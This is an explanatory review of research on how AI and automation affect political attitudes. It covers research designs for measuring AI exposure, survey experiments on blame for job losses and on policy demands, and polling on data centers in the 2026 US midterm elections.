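The usual theory is that technology makes people fear for their own jobs and so want more protection from the state. Haslberger and colleagues preregistered hypotheses based on that theory, but the predictions about fear and attitudes to AI failed. Their alternative explanation is sociotropic concern, meaning that people who found ChatGPT useful may have expected to do well themselves but thought that others would not. They did not preregister this explanation, so it needs a separate test. The participants were early adopters who spent about half an hour on the survey,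 so the results may not apply to people whose employers require them to use AI.

Still, the experiment shows that demand for redistribution can rise while hostility to AI falls. A poll in which AI users favor higher unemployment benefits is therefore not evidence of a backlash against AI.

Workers' concerns about AI may not be only about money. *What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, reports a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Workers who valued their job mainly for pay had the most negative view of AI's effect on politics, were furthest to the left on redistribution and were keenest to tear down existing institutions. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is rigged rose most in those who valued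 work for its purpose, community or status.

If expecting harm from AI causes that pessimism, compensating people for lost wages would leave much of the grievance in place. But each person was interviewed only once, so pessimists may simply expect the worst from both AI and politics. Jacobs gives the same warning about a related result. For each standard deviation increase in the perceived threat of automation, the guaranteed income workers would accept to quit was lower by 2 to 4 percentage points of their salary. A pessimistic worker might both accept less to quit and expect AI to automate their job.

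### Why the trade design transfers poorly

Trade-shock studies get around pessimism by measuring a shock that voters' moods could not have caused. Putting AI into the same shift-share formula seems an obvious next step, but the China study relied on hundreds of industries whose imports grew at different rates and times. AI is closer to one national shock. If a region's exposure depends only on how much AI the country uses and how exposed its occupations are, the formula becomes

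X_it = A_t × Σ_j w_ij θ_j

where A_t is national AI use in year t, w_ij is the share of region i's workers in occupation j, and θ_j is that occupation's exposure score. Suppose office jobs score 0.8 and all other jobs 0.1. A region with 40% of its workers in offices gets (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.38 when A_t is 1, and a region with 20% gets 0.24. If AI use doubles, the scores become 0.76 and 0.48. The ranking and the ratio between the regions stay the same, so another year of data adds no new comparison. With imports, furniture towns might be hit hardest in one decade and electronics towns in the next.

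In effect, a study like this compares places that have many office jobs with places that have few, before and after ChatGPT. Higher interest rates, the end of the technology hiring boom and remote work also affected those places differently, and college-educated areas have been drifting toward Democrats for years.

Using hundreds of occupations doesn't solve this, because their exposure tends to move together. When chatbots improve at writing, paralegals, journalists and marketing staff all become more exposed. If the occupations moved in four groups with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective number of shocks would be 1 / (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 3.3. The method needs many more. The China study had about 58, even with related industries grouped together.

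There is also no obvious instrument for AI exposure. Autor and colleagues used other rich countries' imports from China to remove the effects of American demand. But the same few companies released the same chatbots in most rich countries at nearly the same time, so German data on AI use would rank occupations in much the same order as American data. Many of those companies are also American, so some US regions have both a boom in businesses selling AI and workers whom AI may replace, whereas Chinese factories brought no such boom to American towns.

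Antoniades and colleagues avoid the single-shock problem by measuring the growth in AI ads separately in each county, but local events can then affect both the growth figure and the vote. In the trade studies, the growth figure is national, so events in one town can't change it much. A county that attracts a technology company for tax reasons will have more AI ads, more graduates and probably more Democratic votes, even if AI itself changed nobody's vote. Antoniades and colleagues say their design relies on the local mix of occupations being unrelated to other causes of voting, but that isn't enough when the growth figures are also local. They could replace each county's figure with the growth in AI ads for the same occupations in the rest of the country, though the result would again depend on only a few independent shocks.

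### Designs that could do better

AI became able to do different kinds of work at different times, and researchers could use that order to test whether it affects political views. Image generators threatened illustrators before coding agents could do much of a programmer's job. If AI affects politics through people's work, illustrators' views should change first and programmers' later. General economic discontent would be unlikely to reach the two groups in that order. It is hard to date when each group's exposure began, because people may react to news about a tool long before it can do their work.

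Because companies adopt AI at different times, researchers can also compare workers whose employer has just introduced it with similar workers whose employer hasn't yet. Only firms that have not yet adopted AI show what would have happened without it, because its effect may still be growing at firms that adopted it earlier. Suppose adoption raises workers' opposition to AI by 2 points every year, and one firm adopted it in 2024 and another in 2026. In 2026, opposition rises by 2 points in both firms, so a researcher who used the first firm as the comparison group would find no effect, although AI had raised opposition in both.

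Early adopters also differ from other firms. In the Gallup data, Democrats were about nine points more likely than Republicans to work for an organization that had integrated AI tools. Researchers therefore need to follow the same workers before and after their employers adopt AI. About 70% of the people in Bloom and Makridis's sample answered the AI questions at least twice, and the two propose linking AI use at work to voting. Also asking those workers about inflation and their personal finances would show whether adoption changed their views of AI or their view of the economy in general.

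Inglese's study of British graduates comes closest to this kind of design. It uses the British Election Study's internet panel, which interviewed people repeatedly from 2017 to 2024, and scores each field of study by how exposed its graduates' likely jobs are to AI. It then compares changes in the same people's views before and after ChatGPT's release, using three exposure indices.

The effects were small. One standard deviation more exposure raised support for redistribution by 0.026, 0.004 or 0.022 on a five-point scale, depending on the index. One index showed a 1-point rise in Labour voting, and the other two showed no clear effect. None showed an effect on support for the populist party Reform UK. Of the 15 estimates for attitudes and votes, two were significant at the 5% level, and they came from different indices. Chance would produce about one. Inglese acknowledges that the study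 has no clean control group, since every field is exposed to some degree. ChatGPT was released during a winter of very high inflation in Britain, which could have affected graduates in low-paid fields more than others.

Comparisons between countries don't depend on occupations. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, while it remained available in neighboring countries. That is long enough to study whether access changes what people think of AI, but much too short to affect jobs or votes. Longer restrictions would be more informative, though governments that restrict AI for years may do so because their voters already distrust it.

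All of these designs need placebo tests that apply the same exposure scores to elections before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Suppose one standard deviation of exposure predicts a Democratic gain of 1.5 points in each earlier election and 2.0 points in 2024. Only the extra half point could be evidence of an effect of AI, and only if the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. European researchers could run the same test on survey data from the early 2000s, when workers had the same kinds of jobs but chatbots were not yet in use.

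Votes alone would still not show whether voters' grievance was about AI. Surveying the same people about AI, migration and pay before and after their employer adopts AI could show which of these views changed along with their vote.

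## Survey experiments on blame and policy demands

Election results can show that automation moved votes, but not whether voters blamed machines. Survey experiments come closer to answering that question. Researchers randomly vary what respondents read or see, such as the reason given for a factory's layoffs, and compare the groups' answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in income, party and temperament, so a difference too large to be luck must come from what they read or saw.

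### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

Many researchers suspect that people whose jobs are threatened by machines blame immigrants and foreign workers. The political scientist Nicole Wu looked for signs of this in the 2016 American National Election Studies, an academic survey in which respondents describe their jobs in their own words. She matched 2,652 respondents to estimates of how likely each occupation was to be computerized. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favor tighter limits on immigration. The pattern held after she adjusted for education, income, party, nationalism, import competition in the worker's industry and the size of the local foreign-born population.

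Automation and imports often threaten the same jobs, so Wu separately analyzed people whose jobs face little competition from imports, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Among them, automation risk predicted hostility to trade and immigration about as strongly as in the full sample, or more strongly.

This correlation doesn't prove misattribution, because the survey asked people for their views on trade and immigration but didn't ask what they thought was threatening their jobs. A cashier may know that self-checkout machines threaten her job and still want less immigration, because she expects to look for another job soon and wants fewer rivals. She may also have picked up her views from politicians. In Pew's data, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans viewed free trade agreements positively in 2014, but by 2017–2018 more than two-thirds of Democrats and barely a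 third of Republicans did. Automation can't have changed the two parties' jobs enough in a few years to explain that split.

Past automation also fits the theory less well than future risk does. Workers whose jobs already relied heavily on automation were no more hostile to immigration than others, and more supportive of trade. Wu suggests that these workers survived technological change and may have gained from it. But among people who were no longer working, those from more automated occupations favored more protection from trade and tighter limits on immigration.

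*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Diana Mutz (2021) and Wu for the point that parties often talk about trade and immigration rather than technology, which tends to stir up resentment of outsiders.

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports an experiment on how people respond when they know that technology is the threat. Direct cues about technology displacing workers made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to support higher tariffs. Participants remained reluctant to support limits on technology.

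These participants had just read that technology displaces workers, so ignorance of the cause can't explain their answers. Wu argues that Americans like technology and therefore try to protect workers by other means, at the expense of groups they already consider unwelcome. If she is right, correcting people's beliefs about what causes job losses would do little to change the policies they demand.

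### What the comparison group reads

Colombe Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022) points out that Wu's comparison group did not read about any layoffs, so the difference between Wu's groups combines a reaction to layoffs with a reaction to technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of people support higher tariffs if they read no bad news, 38% if they read about layoffs with no stated cause, and 40% if they read that robots caused the layoffs. Comparing the last group with the first gives an effect of 10 points, but 8 of those points are a reaction to layoffs whatever their cause, and only 2 are a reaction to robots.

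Ladreit ran an experiment that avoids this problem. In August and September 2022, she surveyed 2,977 Americans, who all read about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its workers. One group's story gave no reason for the layoffs. Another group read that machines would replace the workers. A third group read the story about machines after learning that an international ranking placed the US government among the most effective in the world.

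Naming automation as the cause had almost no effect on support for retraining and financial aid, for taxes and regulations on firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. In the group that read no cause, 35.7% said that firms are justified in replacing workers with robots if they get better work at lower cost. The share was 4.2 percentage points higher among people who read about machines. They also became more worried about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not on their own.

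A result of "no effect" is only as strong as the sample is large. With about 990 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is

√(1/990 + 1/990) ≈ 0.045 standard deviations

Ladreit's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.13 standard deviations (2.8 times its standard error), which is about 6.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Its results therefore make a large reaction to automation unlikely, but it could easily have missed a shift of 3 points, which would be enough to decide a close election.

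### Correcting people's beliefs

If people oppose trade because they wrongly blame it for job losses, learning that machines are the bigger cause should soften their opposition. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested this in three studies. In each, raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers, according to Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). Participants kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

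As Ladreit describes the research, the information corrected participants' views of how much automation threatens American jobs but didn't change their views on trade, immigration and redistribution. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the misattribution theory, in which a mistaken belief about jobs makes people hostile to foreigners and correcting the belief ends the hostility. But people may become hostile because of a mistake and stay hostile for other reasons, and one short text may not be enough to undo the effect of years of campaign speeches.

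Ladreit did find one sign of misattribution. After participants read the articles, she asked whether they had ever lost a job to a robot. In the group whose article gave no cause for the layoffs, people who said yes supported restricting immigration 0.42 standard deviations more than the others did. In the group whose article said only that machines would replace the workers, the gap was 0.16 and not statistically significant. She concludes that misperceptions of the cause partly explain why robots have increased hostility to trade and immigration.

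This conclusion has two problems. First, a gap can be significant in one group and not in another without the two gaps being reliably different. Here the gaps differ by 0.26, but their standard errors are about 0.12 and 0.13, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. Second, these people had said that a robot took their job, so they were not confused about their own case. They may have assumed that immigrants or imports caused the layoffs in the article, but that is a different mistake from misattributing their own job loss.

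Other experiments have changed policy demands. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes one in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, and plan to join a union rather than learn new skills or switch occupation. These results may differ from Ladreit's because of whose jobs people were afraid for. Ladreit's article made participants worry about American workers in general, which may not be enough to change what they want from the government.

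Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans for *The End of Work Feels Near* and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading scientific findings about the likely effects reduced those concerns. It also shifted policy demands in opposite directions depending on what people already believed about the future of work, so an average effect near zero can hide real changes among people with different beliefs.

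### The same layoffs with different causes

Researchers can also keep the layoffs identical and change only the explanation. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind, run in the summer of 2018 with 6,355 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most participants read a news story about a garment factory that was about to close. Depending on the version, the cause was falling demand, new labor-saving technology, bad management, or a move of production to a rich country, to a poor country, or to a poor country with abusive working conditions. A comparison group read about changes at the factory without any job losses. Everyone then chose between no government action, financial help for the workers, and protection from imports.

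Compared with the group that read about no job losses, demand for financial help rose by 10% or less, while demand for trade protection rose by between 20% and 200%. But demand for protection started from a much lower base. Fewer than 12% of the comparison group wanted it, and most of those in the group who wanted action preferred financial help. A 20% rise in demand for protection is therefore less than 2.4 percentage points, and a 200% rise is less than 24 points.

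People wanted more protection from imports even when the cause in the story was technology or falling demand, which a tariff wouldn't fix. When the cause was trade, the increase was two to three times as large. Changing the country in the story from France to Cambodia raised demand for protection by 6 points. Bad management raised demand for financial help but barely affected demand for tariffs. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people didn't want to reward the managers, who would have benefited from protection along with the workers.

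The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general. Still, every version of the story described the same job losses, so differences in responses between versions must come from the stated cause. People evidently care about how jobs disappear as well as the loss itself. Clinton supporters who read about trade became as protectionist as Trump supporters who had not read about job losses, which suggests that a campaign could shift these views considerably by choosing which cause to talk about.

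Brutger and Guisinger (2021) compared news coverage of General Motors' announcement that it would close several plants. Local newspapers such as the Detroit Free Press gave more detail on how workers and unions reacted. Financial and industry outlets focused on the company's savings and on government policies, while political outlets focused on President Trump's promise to save American jobs. Readers of different outlets could therefore blame different things for the same closure.

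### Why knowing the cause may not turn people against technology

Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* that voters need not be mistaken to prefer tariffs to limits on robots, because many want their country to be self-sufficient. Tariffs serve that goal by reducing imports, while limits on American robots would work against it by holding back an industry that exports advanced technology.

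Their model divides a country into people who gain from a change in the economy and people who lose:

winners' income = I + αA(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − α)A(p) + ℓ(t)

I is everyone's income before the change. A is the country's total gain, which shrinks as the government sets a stricter policy p, such as a tariff or a limit on automation. α is greater than 1 and measures how unevenly that gain is shared. The winners pay a transfer t, and a smaller amount ℓ(t) reaches the losers, because taxes and benefits waste some money.

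In the worked example, I is 10, α is 1.25, A is 10 − p² and ℓ(t) is ln(t + 1). With no government action, winners have 22.5 and losers 7.5. A policy of p = 1 gives winners 21.25 and losers 7.75, so winners lose 1.25 and losers gain 0.25. A transfer that gave losers the same 0.25 would cost winners only about 0.28. Someone who cared only about incomes would therefore start with transfers, whatever caused the losses. Someone who also valued self-sufficiency would lean toward tariffs when the losses came from imports, and even more toward transfers when they came from American machines.

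Chaudoin and Mangini tested this on 3,154 Americans in September and October 2020. All of them read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan, but the stated cause was either automation with American technology, automation with foreign technology, a move to another US state or a move abroad. Participants rated three policies from 0 to 100. The table shows each policy's share of a person's total support in the October wave.

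| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Raise tariffs | Raise unemployment benefits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| American automation | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign automation | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Move to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Move abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

People who read about American automation put the least weight on limiting automation, even less than people whose story didn't mention automation. That weight was 2.3 points higher when the technology was foreign. These differences fit the theory, but they are small. Contrary to the theory, a move abroad did not increase the weight on tariffs significantly more than a move to another state did. Only 63% of participants could later identify the cause in their story, so the effect on people who noticed it was probably larger.

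If the theory is right, the nationality of AI companies should affect how much opposition they face. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that an influx of foreign automation would lead economic nationalists to support limits on the technology, including on the American version. Their experiment was about robots in a car plant, so it is unclear whether people would react the same way to a Chinese chatbot replacing office workers.

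### Fairness and prices

In most experiments on automation, researchers tell people only about lost jobs. Magistro and colleagues also included the benefits in their experiment with about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. One group read about job and wage losses at a firm that was introducing new technology. Another read that the firm would gain some jobs, lose others and possibly lower its prices. The rest saw tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

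Both groups that learned about benefits thought the firm's decision was fairer than the group that read only about losses did. The vague description raised perceived fairness more than the figures did, perhaps because people imagined larger benefits than the tables showed. Price cuts had the largest effect. When the technology lowered prices by 20% to 50%, people were much more likely to consider it fair and were less sensitive to changes in jobs and wages.

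None of this information changed which policies people wanted. All three groups liked retraining best and restrictions on trade and on skilled immigration least. Magistro and colleagues think fairness could still affect the issue's salience. Their result also suggests one way economic discontent could affect opinions of AI. If people judge automation partly by what happens to prices, a company that automates during inflation may get little credit for efficiency, because its customers never see a lower price.

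Political rhetoric can shift judgments of fairness in the opposite direction. Magistro and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Jeffrey in which politicized language about automation made people more likely to think the resulting inequality would be unfair, which raised support for redistribution. Ladreit's neutral news story, by contrast, made people more accepting of automation. Political anger about AI may therefore depend less on learning that it eliminates jobs than on being told that this is unjust.

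### Speeches and petitions about AI

The largest of these experiments covered AI as well as robots. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Of these, 3,304 read no speech, and the rest each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages, and gains concentrated among technology tycoons, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised to promote automation and AI while protecting workers.

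Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons and picked the policies they preferred. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each speech's effect on the answers in percentage points.

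| | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

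The pessimistic speech clearly raised demand for intervention, but its effect on willingness to sign was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore applies only to the optimistic and balanced speeches. The optimistic speech mostly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech mostly reduced willingness to sign the optimistic one.

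The comparison with people who read nothing may also understate how much the speeches mobilized people. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before continuing, and some quit at that point. Those who continued may have been tired of the survey by the time they reached the petitions. Tiredness should have affected readers of all three speeches about equally, so comparing the speeches with each other is safer. Readers of the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than readers of the other two. A politician who wants people to act on AI would therefore do better to warn them than to reassure them, though warning them may work no better than saying nothing.

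About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did so on Change.org. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not link signatures on the site to the speeches, so the experiment measures the speeches' effect on stated willingness to sign, not on signing. They calculate that 3% of the US population would be 6.8 million signatures, but that assumes every American would see the petition at the end of a survey.

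"Intervene" is also a broad word. Someone who wants subsidies for AI companies and someone who wants to ban their products could both say yes, so the 64% does not measure support for limits. When participants chose among nine specific policies, all three speeches slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up big technology firms, for redistribution and for education. Even the optimistic speech had these effects, which suggests that hearing about AI from any politician makes people somewhat more open to intervention. Support for taxing robots was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

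In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy, the reductions were 1 to 3 points, and none was statistically significant. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between countries, and with only 3,700 to 4,000 people in each, the gaps between these estimates may be due to chance.

The pessimistic speech did mobilize some groups. It raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These groups probably overlap, because many people in the second are retired. Battiston and colleagues tested a dozen groups, so some of these results could be flukes. But retired people have no job to lose to AI, so their reaction looks like sociotropic concern. That reading also fits the finding that none of the speeches made participants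 more afraid for their own jobs.

### Showing people what AI can do

Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model performing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for classic redistribution. This is close to a direct test of AI-specific concern, because the videos changed what people knew about AI but not the economy.

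In the British experiment described earlier, by contrast, Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT were less keen on restricting AI and more supportive of generous social policies. The difference may arise because watching a machine do the core of one's job is a very different experience from using it to improve an email. AI's effect on policy demands therefore depends on whether people encounter it as a tool or as a replacement for their work.

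Warnings about the speed of change seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Zhang in which people read forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but hardly changed when they expected job losses to come or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

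Concern also has to affect which candidate people choose. According to Battiston and colleagues, Borwein and co-authors found in 2024 that promises to protect workers win less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. This finding helps explain why parties have said little about AI in their platforms. It also fits Di Tella and Rodrik's evidence that people react more strongly when a job goes abroad than when a machine takes it over.

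People may see less point in political action against technology than against imports. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots but not in counties more exposed to imports, although the two shocks reduced incomes by similar amounts. Their survey experiment suggested that the reason was different beliefs about how effective political action would be. If people who lose work to AI respond the same way, some of them will not vote, and election results will understate how unhappy they are.

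### What random assignment settles

The computer assigns speeches at random, so a participant's gloom about grocery prices can't influence which one she sees. The experiments above can therefore establish whether a message changed the answers of the people who took the survey, without the confounding and reverse causation that make ordinary polls hard to interpret. For this reason, these experiments are the best evidence on how a belief about the cause of job losses affects policy demands.

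These experiments are much weaker evidence about losing a job. Reading about a factory in Michigan doesn't put a participant out of work, and people who have recently been out of work may react differently. Ladreit cites an experiment by Jeffrey and Matakos in which learning about automation and inequality had little effect overall but changed views on redistribution among people who had lost work in the COVID-19 pandemic. If that result is right, economic hardship makes people more receptive to messages about automation. But in Ladreit's own experiment, participants who had ever been unemployed were no more likely to want social policies after reading about robots. She notes that a job loss years ago is less vivid than one during the pandemic. An experiment with people who have just lost their jobs would be a better test, but researchers would need to know what caused each job loss before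 they could tell participants.

Most of the experiments also measured answers within minutes. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. The follow-up shows that the effect of a single speech didn't last, but a campaign that repeated the message for months might still have a lasting effect.

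Each participant in the Battiston experiment read one politician's view without a rebuttal, but in a campaign people would also hear the other side. Opponents of a politician who warned about AI would reply with promises of growth and lower prices, and the work of Magistro and colleagues suggests that such promises make automation seem fairer. Experiments that show both speeches in random order could measure how much of the 6.7 points would remain after a reply.

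The size of the effect also depends on what people have already heard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning about AI persuades 20% of the people who haven't heard it before and nobody else. If 60% of the public has already heard it, the effect in an experiment will be 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points. If 90% has heard it, the effect will be only 2 points. A small effect can therefore mean either that a message doesn't persuade people or that it has already persuaded most of the people it can.

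This matters for the Battiston results because they date from late 2024, before AI became as prominent in American politics as it was in 2026. More Americans now expect AI to cut jobs, so in a repeat of the experiment the pessimistic speech might have less effect on demand for intervention. It might have more effect on signing, because people would know others who had joined a campaign. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 2024 figures are a weak guide to how voters would respond to a politician who campaigned on AI today.

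An experiment also cannot show how much of the existing demand for intervention comes from AI. The 64% of people who wanted politicians to act before reading any speech had formed that opinion from years of news, work, party loyalty and the state of the economy. The 6.7 points are the effect of one more message, not an estimate of how much AI contributes to the 64%.

An experiment could still test whether economic discontent makes people more hostile to AI. Researchers could use Chaudoin and Mangini's design and randomly vary both whether participants see a story about AI replacing workers and whether they see one about a coming recession. If the two stories together raised support for strict limits by more than the sum of their separate effects, fear of a bad economy would be strengthening the reaction to AI.

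## Data centers and the 2026 US elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 show how Americans voted after months of campaigning about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, whereas survey experiments record what people say a few minutes after reading a message. A year earlier, Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, had described data centers as an overlooked issue in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. In 2026, Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

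The evidence on how much data centers mattered in the elections seems contradictory. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar that his firm found after the election that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The side that wanted limits on data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

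Other polls fall between these extremes. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several of them, including one by the firm TrueDot.ai. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by the progressive polling project Navigator.

| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
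| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all and, if so, how much | 33% said they did |
| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| Navigator | Five most important issues in the vote | 60% cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy; data centers not in the top six |
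| Cygnal | What drove the vote | 1% AI |
| Local ballots | Whether to limit or allow data centers in one place | 40 of 41 for limits |

### Rating an issue and choosing one

Voters in the exit poll rated each issue separately, so they could call several important. Lundry reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, compared with 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centers. These add up to 382%, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major. In Cygnal's poll, AI competed with every other reason on the list, and Pew's July survey had already shown that few people choose AI when they can name only one issue.

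The two polls also asked about different things. Cygnal listed AI as an option, while the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together. A voter who opposes a data center because she expects it to raise her power bill might have chosen the cost of living from Cygnal's list.

TrueDot's experiment shows how much the wording matters. The firm surveyed 1,952 registered voters on October 29 and split them in half at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, which assumes there was some influence, and 57% reported some. It first asked the other half whether there had been any influence, and 33% said yes. The gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain it. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but the two halves are still comparable because voters were assigned to them at random. The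 lower figure may be too low, because some voters may answer "no" to finish with the subject quickly. The share of voters who think candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote is probably between a third and a little over half.

People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Measuring the effect of data centers on their votes requires knowing how they would have voted if the candidates had agreed about data centers. A loyal Democrat who hates data centers can honestly call them a major factor, even though she would have voted for the same candidate anyway. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), 98% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans voted for their party's House candidate.

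The 2026 results from ABC, the Associated Press (AP), CBS and NBC are better treated as one poll than as four, because the organizations probably shared a survey. In 2025, all four, along with CNN and Fox, used one poll by the research firm SSRS, according to CBS News (2025). Their 2026 figures are also similar. ABC's come from about 79,500 voters, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000. NBC and CBS both found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, and the AP's finding that about one in four voters called data centers crucial matches NBC's 23%.

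### One issue or a whole candidate

A ballot measure covers a single subject, but a vote for a candidate can't show what the voter thinks about any one issue, because the candidate has a party, a record and positions on other issues.

Many Republicans opposed a data center in their community and still voted for their party. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed one, and 93% voted for a Republican House candidate. Even if the other 7% all opposed a local data center, at least 55% of Republicans (62 − 7), or about 18% of all voters, opposed one and voted Republican.

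In the same figures, Republicans were 33% of voters, and 7% of them didn't vote for their party's House candidate. Those voters were about 2% of the electorate, which is the most that data centers could have turned against the party among people who identified as Republicans. The issue could have moved many more independents, who were another 33% of voters and favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. Some former Republicans may also have started calling themselves independents.

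CBS News reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and in Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centers voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown for the Senate. Party loyalty alone would produce such a pattern. The exit poll found opposition among 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. If opinion about data centers had no effect on anyone's vote, and members of each group voted in their usual proportions, Democrats would have won

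(0.34 × 0.87 × 0.98 + 0.33 × 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.33 × 0.62 × 0.06) / 0.76 ≈ 59%

of the opponents, and about 38% of everyone else. A gap of 21 points would appear even though data centers had not changed a single vote. To show an effect, a pollster would have to find a gap among voters of the same party, and preferably among people who voted the same way in 2024.

Another poll, conducted by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). But Xu and colleagues found Democrats ahead by 20 points on which party was more focused on the cost of living, and by 21 points on healthcare. Their leads on jobs and the economy, corruption, and Social Security and Medicare were smaller, at 9 to 12 points. The questions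 and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a lead of about 20 points was not unique to data centers.

Ohio shows most clearly that support for a position can differ from votes. Brown ran ads calling his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio." *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Brown won by 50% to 45%. If data centers had decided everyone's vote, he should have won by far more. But he might have lost without the issue, because a shift of 3 points from him to Husted would have reversed the result.

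Other successful Democrats besides Brown campaigned on data centers. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had hard-line positions on them. But Democrats won almost everywhere in 2026, including in places where data centers were not an issue. In Navigator's polling, 27% of voters said they were sending a message of change, and 24% said they were sending a message of opposition to Trump.

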